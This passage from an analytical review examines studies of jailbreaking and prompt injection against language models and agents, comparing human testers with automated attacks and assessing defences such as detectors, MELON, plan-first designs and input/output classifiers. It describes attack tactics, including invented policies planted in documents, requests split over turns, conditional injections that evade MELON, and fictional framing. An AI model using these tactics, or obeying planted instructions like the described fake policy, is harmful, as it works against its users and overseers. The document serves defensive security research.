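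| Presents the action as necessary for a harmless goal | 41,416 | 15% | 3.1% |
| Redefines words or concepts | 34,273 | 13% | 1.9% |
| Frames the task as fiction, a game or a simulation | 9,263 | 3% | 3.7% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 100% | 3.2% |

The paper describes these as counts of submissions, but the largest is more than twice the number of submissions the competition received, so they must be counts of attempts. The shares can't be added because the labels overlap. An attempt that invents a prerequisite often also claims a legitimate reason and tells the agent to keep quiet about it, and the table doesn't show which part worked.

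The success rates are also hard to interpret because of overlap and because contestants could repeat a favourite strategy. Still, redefinition did clearly worse than the rest. This may be because it often contradicts something the model has already learned, such as what a well-known software setting does, whereas a model has learned nothing about an invented office procedure. Contestants may also have used redefinition mainly in the harder scenarios. The competition produced no figures on split purposes because each attacker had only one chance to plant text.

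Fictional frames were far more common in a classroom exercise with a chatbot than in the competition. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian model. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand, using seven families of technique. One family, which covers role play, fiction and harmless-sounding contexts such as a claim to be doing academic research, appeared in 51% of the conversations. This family is broader than the competition's label, which explains some of the difference. The targets also differed. The chatbot could only write text, and a story is a more natural excuse for writing something than for changing someone's files.

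Another family covers false facts, gradual escalation and long runs of bad examples. It appeared in only 198 conversations but had the highest success rate of the seven families, 17.2%, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked for what they wanted. Students used only gradual escalation in 36 conversations, and 12 of those succeeded. These numbers are small, and the nine tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Labels also overlapped here, with 2,296 family labels across the 1,364 conversations.

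*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) reports a much higher success rate for "logic traps", 81.4%, which is often repeated online. The study's design can't support any general claim about such attacks. Pathade collected more than 1,400 prompts from jailbreak repositories, internet forums and earlier research, and used a script to replay them against four models from 2023 and 2024. People tend to share jailbreaks that have already worked, so a high success rate on the models of the time is unsurprising. The scoring relied partly on keywords, and the paper doesn't report how many of the prompts were logic traps.

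None of these studies measured how often filters miss logic manipulation. Li and colleagues tested models without separate filters, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch theirs off, and the students in Rome attacked a model whose only added protection was its system prompt. The counts show which attacks people try and which ones succeed against the model itself.

### How defenders respond, and where each response falls short

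Judging the whole conversation is the natural defence against an attacker who splits a purpose over several messages. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the judge. They gave it all the user's messages from 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked whether the user was attempting one. It detected the attempt in 65.9% of the conversations, and in 78.0% when the researchers added their list of techniques to its instructions. It missed the same 18 conversations in both tests.

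The list of techniques seems to help, but all 91 conversations were attacks, so the test doesn't show how many innocent conversations GPT-5 would have flagged. The researchers had also left out attacks on the system prompt's own restrictions, because they considered malicious intent in those cases subjective. A false policy or an invented exception would be most useful to an attacker in those cases, and if people can't agree on which ones are malicious, an automated judge has no reliable standard to learn from.

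Giarrusso and colleagues regard false positives as the less serious error because they only block harmless prompts. That may be right for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it is harder to accept for an office assistant, which reads thousands of ordinary documents for each malicious one. One of Scale's testers said that every defence they had attacked was too safe, and that as a user they would look for another product. Employees who switch to an unguarded tool get no protection from the guardrail.

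Judging the whole conversation also has limits. The user's purpose may become clear only in the last message, when they already have most of the pieces. An attacker can also ask for each piece in a new conversation, and the judge will evaluate each one separately unless the developer links the conversations, which requires storing and searching what users write. Even with every message, the judge can't check whether the office has a policy on catering prices.

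Another response is to disregard any claim that the guardrail can't verify, as Scale's graders do with cover stories. The guardrail would then treat a novelist's request for working instructions like anyone else's. This removes much of the advantage of fictional frames and false credentials, but it also means refusing people whose reasons are genuine. The filter also has to recognise what an attacker is requesting when they have renamed it, a problem that Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier to address.

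Defenders can counter indirect prompt injection by restricting what untrusted text can trigger, instead of trying to recognise bad text. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted material away from decisions about which actions to take. For example, Dana's assistant could list the permitted actions based on her request alone, before opening any documents. The documents could supply names and dates but could not add an action to the list. The false notice about access rules would fail however convincing it was, because Dana had not asked the assistant to add anyone to the chat workspace.

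The caterer's note would still work, because it changes what the summary contains and requires no additional action. The restriction is also weak when the task already involves the kind of action the attacker wants, as in most of the competition's scenarios. An assistant that sorts Dana's inbox needs permission to mark messages as read, and an attacker can use that permission to hide an urgent one. Dana will also sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps on a colleague's checklist. The company could block the caterer's note by letting the assistant accept policies only from a folder that administrators control, but someone would have to keep the folder complete, or the assistant would ignore real rules. Restrictions on untrusted documents also don't stop Dana if she is the attacker, because the assistant is supposed to act on her messages.

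## Professional testers against trained refusals, 2024

The 537 jailbreaks that Scale AI's testers labelled by tactic came from an experiment in the summer of 2024. Several new defences had almost completely stopped automated attacks, and Li and colleagues tested whether they would also stop people. Most earlier evaluations had sent the model a single message and scored its reply, but chatbot users can send further messages. The study appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The models it tested were small even for 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products.

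### The defences and the testers

All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. None had a separate input or output filter, and the system prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. The experiment therefore tested only changes to the model itself, mainly to how it refuses.

Two of the defences, RR and Cygnet, interfere with the model's internal activity when it begins to represent something harmful. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal states during training so that it learns to refuse despite this. DeRTa trains the model to stop and refuse even when partway through a harmful reply. Three of the defences were open for anyone to run. Cygnet belonged to the company Gray Swan, which gave permission for the test.

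The testers had to obtain answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. The largest categories were misinformation (54 requests), illegal activities (53), cybercrime (52), and chemical and biological harm (42).

At least six people worked on each defence. Most had tested three or more leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers with degrees, but only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. They had a chat window and a choice of three settings for how random the replies were. They could not see the model's probabilities, edit its earlier replies or write the opening of its next one.

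### How an attempt became a counted success

A tester had at most 30 minutes for each request and then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. After a partial success, in which the model had answered only some of the request, a second tester started over without seeing the first tester's work. A reviewer then checked every claim of full success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third tester made a fresh attempt, and another reviewer checked any resulting success. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the approved conversations and could only remove successes.

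A false success therefore had to get past the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o was known to often accept replies that answered only part of a request, or harmful text unrelated to it, and a human reviewer could catch both.

GPT-4o rejected between 5.7% and 11.6% of the successes that reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. If the reviewers were right every time, the testers' success rate against RR was about 58%, not the published 51.7%. Li and colleagues accepted this risk because they preferred to understate the human result.

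The second and third attempts work in the opposite direction, because the study reports a per-target rate. Suppose that testers claim full success on 50% of requests and partial success on 20%, and that reviewers accept 90% of the claims of full success. With one attempt per request, the success rate before GPT-4o's check would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. With the extra attempts, it would be:

- claims after the second attempts: 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 60%
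- claims the reviewer accepts: 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%
- successes added by third attempts: 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7%
- total: 56.7%

The rate rises by almost 12 points even though no tester has become more skilful. These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a request is equally hard for each new tester. The design also limited the effect, because requests on which the first tester failed outright did not go to a second.

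Real attackers might do better than this procedure allowed. They would probably want answers to a few requests, not 240, and could spend days on each or recruit more people.

### Results against people and programs

Li and colleagues used the benchmark's default settings to run six automated attacks on the three open defences. Two attacks used the model's internal workings, and the other four used only its outputs. The combined figure in the table counts a request as broken if any attack succeeded.

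| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack | Average time to a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not run | 0% (its authors' own tests) | 16.5 minutes |

People beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 percentage points on DeRTa, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. People stayed well below 70% on RR, and the automated attacks together broke DeRTa on most requests, so neither defense fits the contrast in the study's abstract between human success rates above 70% and single-digit rates for automated attacks. Counted separately, no automated attack got past DeRTa on more than 35% of requests, but the six succeeded on different requests and together covered 68.3%.

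Automated attacks were judged slightly differently. GPT-4o assessed the replies first, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. To see whether GPT-4o was missing successes, the researchers checked 100 replies it had labeled harmless and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be up to about 3%, which across six attacks could add at most 18 points to a combined rate. Missed successes therefore can't explain the gaps on RR and LAT, although they could account for much of the gap on DeRTa.

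The Cygnet comparison is weaker. Cygnet's developers reported the 0% and may have used a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with their 70.4%. Cygnet also had a mechanism that ended a conversation on its public chat site when it detected harmful content. The testers used a programming interface that let them continue afterwards, but the 70.4% counts only the 169 requests on which they succeeded before the mechanism triggered. Including the 17 on which they succeeded afterwards would raise the rate to 77.5%.

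Even with these reservations, automated results poorly predicted how a defence would fare against people. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the six automated attacks, but people broke LAT on far more requests. Cygnet had better automated scores than RR, but the testers found it easier to break. Practice may explain part of these differences, as one tester mentioned discovering a trick while attacking LAT that they had not known when they worked on Cygnet.

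The average times cover only successful attacks, all of which had to fit within the half-hour limit. They would be longer if they included failures. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because RR resisted attacks on the most requests, yet the successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT or Cygnet.

### A model trained to forget

A model that refuses to explain something still contains the knowledge. Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Li and colleagues applied one unlearning method, RMU, to the same Llama model and tested the resulting model with 43 questions about biology that could be used to cause harm.

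The testers had found it hard to succeed on these questions in half an hour, so the researchers removed the time limit. They let the testers choose their questions and stopped the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work, an average of more than five and a half hours per question. They graded the answers by hand because the benchmark's usual judging instructions did not suit technical biology.

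People recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined, a lead of 25.6 percentage points. Their lead over the best single attack was 39.6 points. Recovering an answer is strong evidence against the defence, because a model can't reveal knowledge that the training has removed. The testers succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defences, despite having more time.

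Li and colleagues suggest that the testers lacked the necessary expertise. Someone without training in biology may not recognise that a vague reply contains half of the answer, or know which technical follow-up would bring out the rest. A biologist might have recovered more, which is one reason a generalist's failure does not prove that dangerous knowledge is gone.

The unlearning may also have made the task harder. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested RMU on a different small model, using a measure that compares the length of a text with the length of the prompt needed to produce it. Hazardous knowledge was harder to extract from the treated model than from the original, which suggests some real protection but does not show that the knowledge was completely removed. Only an attack on Scale's model by people with the right expertise could separate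 the two explanations.

### What Scale released

Scale published the testers' successful prompts as a data set called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. Each conversation comes with its main tactic, the time it took and the tester's comments on how they designed the jailbreak. Li and colleagues notified the defences' developers before publishing the data set. Researchers must apply for access, and the licence forbids commercial use.

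The researchers left out from the published data set all the models' replies and, on legal advice, many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The success rates in the table imply 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so the 537 published conversations omit at least a fifth of them. Tests that use this data set therefore have gaps in some of the most dangerous subjects.

### Were people better attackers, or did they have more turns?

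Li and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from the results in the table that people are better than programs at attacking language models. Their testers could send more than one message, and did so in 91.62% of their successful HarmBench attacks, while every automated attack was limited to one message.

The human and automated attacks differed in other ways too. Human testers could vary the randomness of the replies, and some requests went to more than one tester, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which no tester had. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, and a comparison at equal cost might have come out differently.

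The 2024 study tested people only with several turns and programs only with one, so it cannot separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the number of turns. That would require people and programs to attack the same defences, each using single messages in some attacks and several turns in others. Nasr and colleagues came closer in 2025 by giving people and programs the same scenarios.

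Over several turns, an attacker can split up a harmful request and learn from each reply. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested how much the splitting matters by merging the user's messages from each of Scale's 537 human attack conversations into a single message. They made three such versions of each conversation and compared them with the originals on four models.

On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time, and the three single-message versions succeeded between 68.2% and 85.8% of the time. The rate was 89.0% when an attack counted as successful if any of the three versions worked, but that gives the single messages three chances against one, so comparing each version separately is fairer. Across all four models, the separate versions did better than the conversations in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

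The testers' wording evidently mattered at least as much as spreading it over several turns. But on a stricter measure, which counted only replies with the highest possible harmfulness score, the single messages did worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons.

This doesn't show that the testers could have managed without conversations, because they learned what to write by reading the model's replies, and Ha and colleagues started from the finished conversations. Ha and colleagues also used different models from the four that Scale's testers had attacked.

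### Automated attackers that hold conversations

The more direct way to test the human advantage is to give attacking programs several turns. Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* describes such an attacker. The company got language models to act as red teamers and gave them strategies it had developed from human testing. The attacking model planned an approach, adjusted it during the conversation and reviewed the outcome before trying again.

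Against GPT-4o, two such attackers succeeded on 93% and 91% of requests, compared with 98% for human testers. This gap of five to seven percentage points is far smaller than any in the 2024 study. It looks larger when measured by failures, since human testers failed on 2% of requests and the better program on 7%. GPT-4o is also a poor target for comparing attackers because they all succeed so often.

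This result does not show that the gap has closed on the 2024 defences. According to Scale AI, its conversational attackers did worse on strongly defended models than older automated methods that use a model's internals. This suggests that extra turns alone did not make up for the strength of the defence. The attackers also depended partly on people, since human testers had supplied the ideas behind their strategies.

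A newer comparison seems to favour machine-written attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, trained language models to write attacks of two to six turns and kept the 10,389 that succeeded. They then replayed these attacks and Scale's human conversations on five models. With one try per attack and an OpenAI model as the judge, the machine-written set succeeded 80.4% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, against 70.1% for the human set. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the rates were nearly equal, at 69.6% and 67.8%.

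Those two results deserve the most weight because the judge's labels matched those of human graders about 90% of the time on both models. On a small DeepSeek model, the same judge scored the machine-written set at 26.6%, while another scored it at 83.3%. The first judge's labels matched those of human graders on only 13% of a sample of those replies, and the second labeled 60% of the harmless ones harmful.

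Even if the judge is reliable, the comparison is between two static test sets. Scale's testers wrote each conversation in 2024 in response to a particular model and could not adapt it to the new ones. The machine-written attacks were also fixed scripts, but Song and colleagues had selected them for success against several models and had included Scale's conversations in their generators' initial training data. Their results show that newer automated attacks can outperform old human ones, but not that programs are better than people at attacking models.

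Song and colleagues also found that attacks with more turns succeeded more often than single messages with the same harmful aim. But a different program wrote the single messages, so the quality of the writing, as well as the number of turns, may explain the difference. Ha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the effect of the number of turns because it kept the testers' content.

The size of the remaining human lead therefore depends on the target. It was small on GPT-4o, and none of these later comparisons measures how much of the 19.6 to 65.4 point lead would remain if conversational programs attacked the three open defences.

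### How the effort has changed since

Developers have since made some jailbreaks much harder to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

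These hours are not directly comparable with the 12.6 to 17.3 minutes in Scale's study, because Scale's testers could use a new trick for each request, whereas the institute was looking for universal jailbreaks. The improvement was also uneven. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

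## Five hundred contestants against published defences, 2025

In a 2025 competition, Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, set people and a search program against the same simulated office agents. Every attack was a single piece of text planted in something the agent would read. This removed a problem with the 2024 study, in which people and programs had different numbers of turns, making their results harder to compare.

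The competition was part of a larger attempt to break twelve published defences. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a static test set or an automated attack not tailored to the defence. The researchers' automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper came out in October 2025 and is in the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

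### What the contestants could see and do

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The 40 challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an employee's email, calendar, Slack workspace and travel bookings. Each AgentDojo scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's harmful task. For example, the user might ask who is coming to an event, while the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. Contestants wrote the injected text, which the agent read in a calendar entry or a message.

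Contestants knew both tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. They had much more feedback than attackers in an earlier contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), who sent emails to a simulated assistant and could not see any of its output. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that automated attacks are stronger when the attacker can see the defending model's reasoning, and human attackers probably benefit too.

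The contestants knew less about their targets than security testers usually assume an attacker knows. The organisers hid the models behind pseudonyms and did not tell contestants that some of the agents had a defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence, so by their own standard the competition could have been a harder test.

A successful submission earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. A program checked each submission, and human judges heard appeals when the check went wrong. To score, a contestant had to get the agent to complete the user's task as well as the harmful one. The paper's main results count attacks whether or not the agent completed the user's task, because the automated attacks did not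 have to meet that requirement.

### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. An attacker can get past both with planted text that looks like a necessary step towards the request.

A second approach is to train the model to resist attacks, as with MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its reported failure rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed set of standard attacks, but the researchers' search program broke it on 96% of scenarios.

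Detectors filter the material an agent reads. Three of the four tested (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A detector can recognise text that resembles its training examples, but many of the successful attacks read like office paperwork. In one, the attacker claimed that a new company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting.

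The remaining defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON compares two runs of the agent, the second with a dummy task in place of the user's request. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) based this comparison on the observation that an agent under a successful attack depends less on the user's task when choosing its next action. The check fails when the planted text makes the harmful action conditional on the real task, because the action never appears in the second run. The search program found by chance some texts that worked in only one run, and it found the conditional approach quickly once the researchers had described MELON to it.

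Contestants beat defences of every kind they faced. They produced 69 successful injections against MELON. Nasr and colleagues report hundreds of successes against the detectors, including 123 "even under the strictest setting". Contestants also beat each of the two prompt-based defences on all six models in the published tables. The paper's overview lists human attacks on eight of the twelve defences, but the appendix on the competition describes five: the two prompt-based ones, PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and MELON.

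### People against a search program

The program worked much as a contestant did. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro received some past attempts with their results and wrote eight new candidates. The program tried each one on the agent, and another model scored the outcome from 1 to 10. The program stored the best and most varied attempts and drew examples from them for the next round. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The 1-to-10 scale let the program identify which failures were close, which a pass or fail result would not have done, although automated attackers can also learn to exploit a flawed scorer.

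People and the program attempted 29 of the same scenarios. On each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 20 (69%).

The first figure counts hundreds of people as a single attacker, which raises the success rate just as repeated attempts do. If 300 contestants each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, even though almost all of them would fail. The paper also describes people as more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but that count excludes everyone else's queries. If 300 people each made 50 attempts at a scenario, they would make 15,000 in total, compared with the program's 800.

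The program had only one run per scenario. If its 31% failure rate were due entirely to chance, three independent runs would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.31³, or about 97%, but more runs would not help if it failed the same nine scenarios every time. Nasr and colleagues observed large differences between runs and expect repetition to help considerably, which suggests that some of the gap between the program and the contestants comes from the number of attempts.

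Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but little data exists. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, or about 22 scenarios, which was roughly two more than the program. The other two did worse than the program. All three had chosen to attempt everything, and none had to spend equal effort on each scenario. On this evidence, a skilled and persistent individual was about as good as the program in 2025, but we can't conclude that people in general were better.

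The relevant figure depends on who is likely to attack. A company that puts an agent on the open internet faces something like the crowd, and one success may be enough if the person who finds it shares it. The individual figures are a better guide for a company worried about one disgruntled supplier. The researchers set out to learn whether these defences can be broken at all, and the crowd's 100% is the relevant result for that question, however many people it took.

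Newer systems appear to be harder targets. In 2025, the search by Nasr and colleagues broke an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 80 of the AgentDojo scenarios they used, with a median of 13 queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes an adaptive attacker that broke 6 of the same 80 scenarios within 25 queries to the defending model. The attackers differ as well as the targets, and 25 queries is a low limit, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

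### Why some defended agents did worse

For each of the five defences, the organisers chose one pair of tasks and ran it with and without the defence on six models. They used two models in all five tests. They calculated the success rate per attempt by dividing the number of successful submissions by the total number of submissions.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without → with | Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, without → with |
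|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% → 43.7% | 10.7% → 21.4% |
| Repeating the request | 4.4% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 12.0% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% → 23.8% | 4.7% → 7.8% |
| Protect AI's detector | 2.9% → 4.8% | 12.8% → 32.5% |
| MELON | 2.7% → 0.3% | 5.0% → 2.1% |

Across the 30 pairings of six models with five defences, the rate was higher with the defence in 17, lower in 10 and the same in 3. On a naive reading of the tables, a company would often be safer without the defence.

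A detector is very unlikely to make an attack more successful. It reads the planted text and either blocks it or lets it through, so the text succeeds only if it passes the detector and then works on the agent. Adding a detector should therefore leave any given text's chance of success the same or lower it. If the measured success rate rises, it is probably because different people submitted different texts.

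A filter can make every contestant less successful while the overall success rate rises, if more of the submissions come from experienced contestants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter blocks one attack in five, whoever wrote it. Without the filter, novices succeed 5% of the time and experienced contestants 50%. The undefended agent gets 900 submissions from novices and 100 from experienced contestants, which gives 45 + 50 = 95 successes in 1,000, or 9.5%. With the filter, the two groups' rates fall to 4% and 40%. But if 450 submissions now come from novices and 550 from experienced contestants, there are 18 + 220 = 238 successes, or 23.8%, more than double the rate without the filter.

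The competition could have produced such shifts in several ways. Contestants were not assigned to agents at random, and they could make as many attempts as they liked. Nasr and colleagues say that most of the attacks may have come from inexperienced people or people repeatedly resubmitting the same text. Because the tasks were identical, a contestant who had beaten the undefended agent could also try the same text on the defended one. People who had already succeeded also submitted shorter texts, some of which would work while others would fail because they cut too much.

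The search program serves as a check because it could not choose where to spend its effort. It did better against a defended system than against the same model undefended in only 3 of 28 combinations, and never by more than six percentage points. PromptGuard made almost no difference to its results. Reversals of 15 or 20 points appear only in the human data, which suggests that the contestants caused them.

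Harm from spotlighting and repetition is harder to rule out, because both add text to the prompt and could in principle confuse a model. The search results show no sign of serious harm. With spotlighting, the program's success rate stayed at 99% or more on three models and fell from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. This drop also counts against the paper's statement that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model.

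The tables can't be used to rank the defences either, because the tasks differed between defences. Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence failed 2.7% of the time on the tasks chosen for MELON and 28.8% on those chosen for spotlighting. MELON's low failure rates may be partly due to a pair of tasks that were hard to attack, although its rate was below the undefended one for five of the six models, a better record than any other defence in the competition.

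### The rows of 0.0%

Nasr and colleagues write that competitors defeated every challenge, but five entries in their tables are 0.0%. One is for Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON. The other four are for GPT-5 on the tasks chosen for Protect AI's detector, with and without the detector, at two levels of reasoning effort.

Rounding could reconcile the claim with the tables, since a single success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. The criteria for success might also differ. If success in the tables requires the agent to finish the user's task but success in the claim does not, an attack that made the agent send the forbidden email but abandon the user's question would count only towards the claim. Or "challenge" might mean a pair of tasks with a given defence, whichever model was running, so that a success on any of the six models would be enough.

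The appendix does not settle the matter, because it gives no submission counts for individual rows, and its 60 rows (five defences × six models × two conditions) do not match the 40 challenges. It would be unsafe to cite the competition as proof that people broke GPT-5 on that travel task, or MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rows don't directly contradict the separate finding that at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 shared scenarios.

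### What the detectors cost

A detector that blocks ordinary documents stops the agent from doing its job. Nasr and colleagues measured this effect by the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agent completed. The table lists this share alongside the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search program.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
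|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 76% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the request | 73% | 75% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 77% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 42% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 66% | 0% | 89% |

With Protect AI's detector or PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed little more than half as many tasks as before. PIGuard at least gave some protection, stopping the fixed attack completely and holding the search attack to a 71% success rate, the lowest in the column. But an office whose assistant could no longer do about half its work would probably switch the detector off, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that even this protection would remain if someone tuned the detector to an acceptable false positive rate.

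The paper says that all the detectors substantially reduce usefulness, but its figures for PromptGuard don't support this. Gemini completed 72% of tasks with PromptGuard and 74% without. PromptGuard seems to have had so little effect on usefulness because it blocked very little. Even the fixed attack, a well-known template, still worked 26% of the time. The two agents the contestants attacked were therefore probably much alike, which helps explain the contestants' 23.8% against 9.3%.

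A low attack rate, like a high catch rate, can mislead because a defence may achieve it by blocking useful content. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested MELON on questions about documents that contained planted text. MELON let few attacks through, but it did so by discarding the document, and correct answers fell to 9.8% on one set of questions and 0.86% on another with longer documents. These numbers probably exaggerate the loss in an office, because they come from a competitor's test of question answering, whereas Zhu and colleagues built MELON for agents that use tools. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* is closer to the original setting. It had coding assistants read the code of MELON, Data Sentinel and a third defence and write attacks tailored to each, and reports that attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

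### Designs that plan before they read

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. They name Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard as examples. In the simplest version, the agent lists the actions it is permitted to take, as Dana's assistant could do before opening a document. In stricter versions, the agent also fixes the order of the steps.

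In most of the study's scenarios, the agent could plan every step from the user's request alone, so attacks on CaMeL were bound to fail and testing them would have told the researchers little. Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped write the paper that introduced CaMeL, so its exemption from testing deserves scrutiny, but the technical argument for it is sound. Even so, the exemption means that the study is evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, not against every published defence.

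The researchers say these designs are not a complete solution, because they suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. For many useful requests, the agent can't plan its actions in advance. If Dana says, "Deal with whatever the landlord is asking for," the agent has to read the landlord's email before it can decide what to do, so anything an attacker has put in the email can influence that decision.

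Even a complete plan can leave the attacker some influence. Suppose Dana asks the agent to send her floor plan to the address on the builder's quotation. Opening the quotation, finding the address and sending the file are all in the plan, but whoever wrote the quotation chose the address. Or suppose she asks it to book the larger room if the caterer needs a kitchen, and the smaller one otherwise. The caterer can't add a third option but can decide between the two by lying about the kitchen. Designers can add checks on where each piece of data came from and where it may go, but the agent will then refuse more often or ask Dana more questions. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on scenarios like these, where the right action depends partly on what the agent reads.

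*AttriGuard* (2026) found a similar weak point in a different design, which tries to establish whether the user's request or the retrieved text caused each action. Its developers attacked it with a search adapted from the 2025 study, allowing 200 queries per scenario. In every successful attack, the harmful goal could pass for a sensible part of the user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise tests its own defence with six adaptive automated attacks, though on only 40 AgentDojo cases. Nasr and colleagues had asked academics who propose a defence to go further, by spending time trying to break it by hand and publishing it in a form that makes it easy for others to do the same.

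Other designers have moved the protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive automated attacks on nine set-ups that were meant to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception used ordinary program code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, as with a password. It is harder to write for Dana's assistant, because nobody can list in advance every email it should not send.

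Meta, which makes PromptGuard, recommends limiting what an agent can do. Its *Practical AI Agent Security* sets out a "Rule of Two", inspired by a Chromium browser project policy and Simon Willison's writing on agents. An unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Dana's assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, searches her mailbox and sends replies. Under the rule, she would have to approve its actions herself or do without one of the abilities.

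## Bug bounties against input and output classifiers

Several of the detectors that contestants beat in the 2025 competition were small models trained on known attacks. Anthropic has built larger filters with the narrower job of stopping its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has paid outsiders to try to break them. Such payments are called bug bounties, and software companies have long offered them to people who report security flaws. Participants have spent thousands of hours on Anthropic's bounties, and nearly all the published results come from Anthropic.

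### Filters trained from written rules

To train a filter, a developer needs many examples of harmful and harmless text. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs from a "constitution", a list of rules naming the kinds of content to block and allow. For example, the rules forbid help with buying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without trained refusals wrote requests and replies to fit each rule. Other programs translated and reworded these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. The researchers then trained one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

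The researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded reply might get past the output classifier. The output classifier re-estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Once it stops a reply, the reply can't resume, even if the rest would have been harmless. In use, the highest estimate therefore determines whether a reply is stopped, so during training the researchers gradually switched from scoring the estimate at each token to scoring the highest estimate so far.

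### Why the prize was for a universal jailbreak

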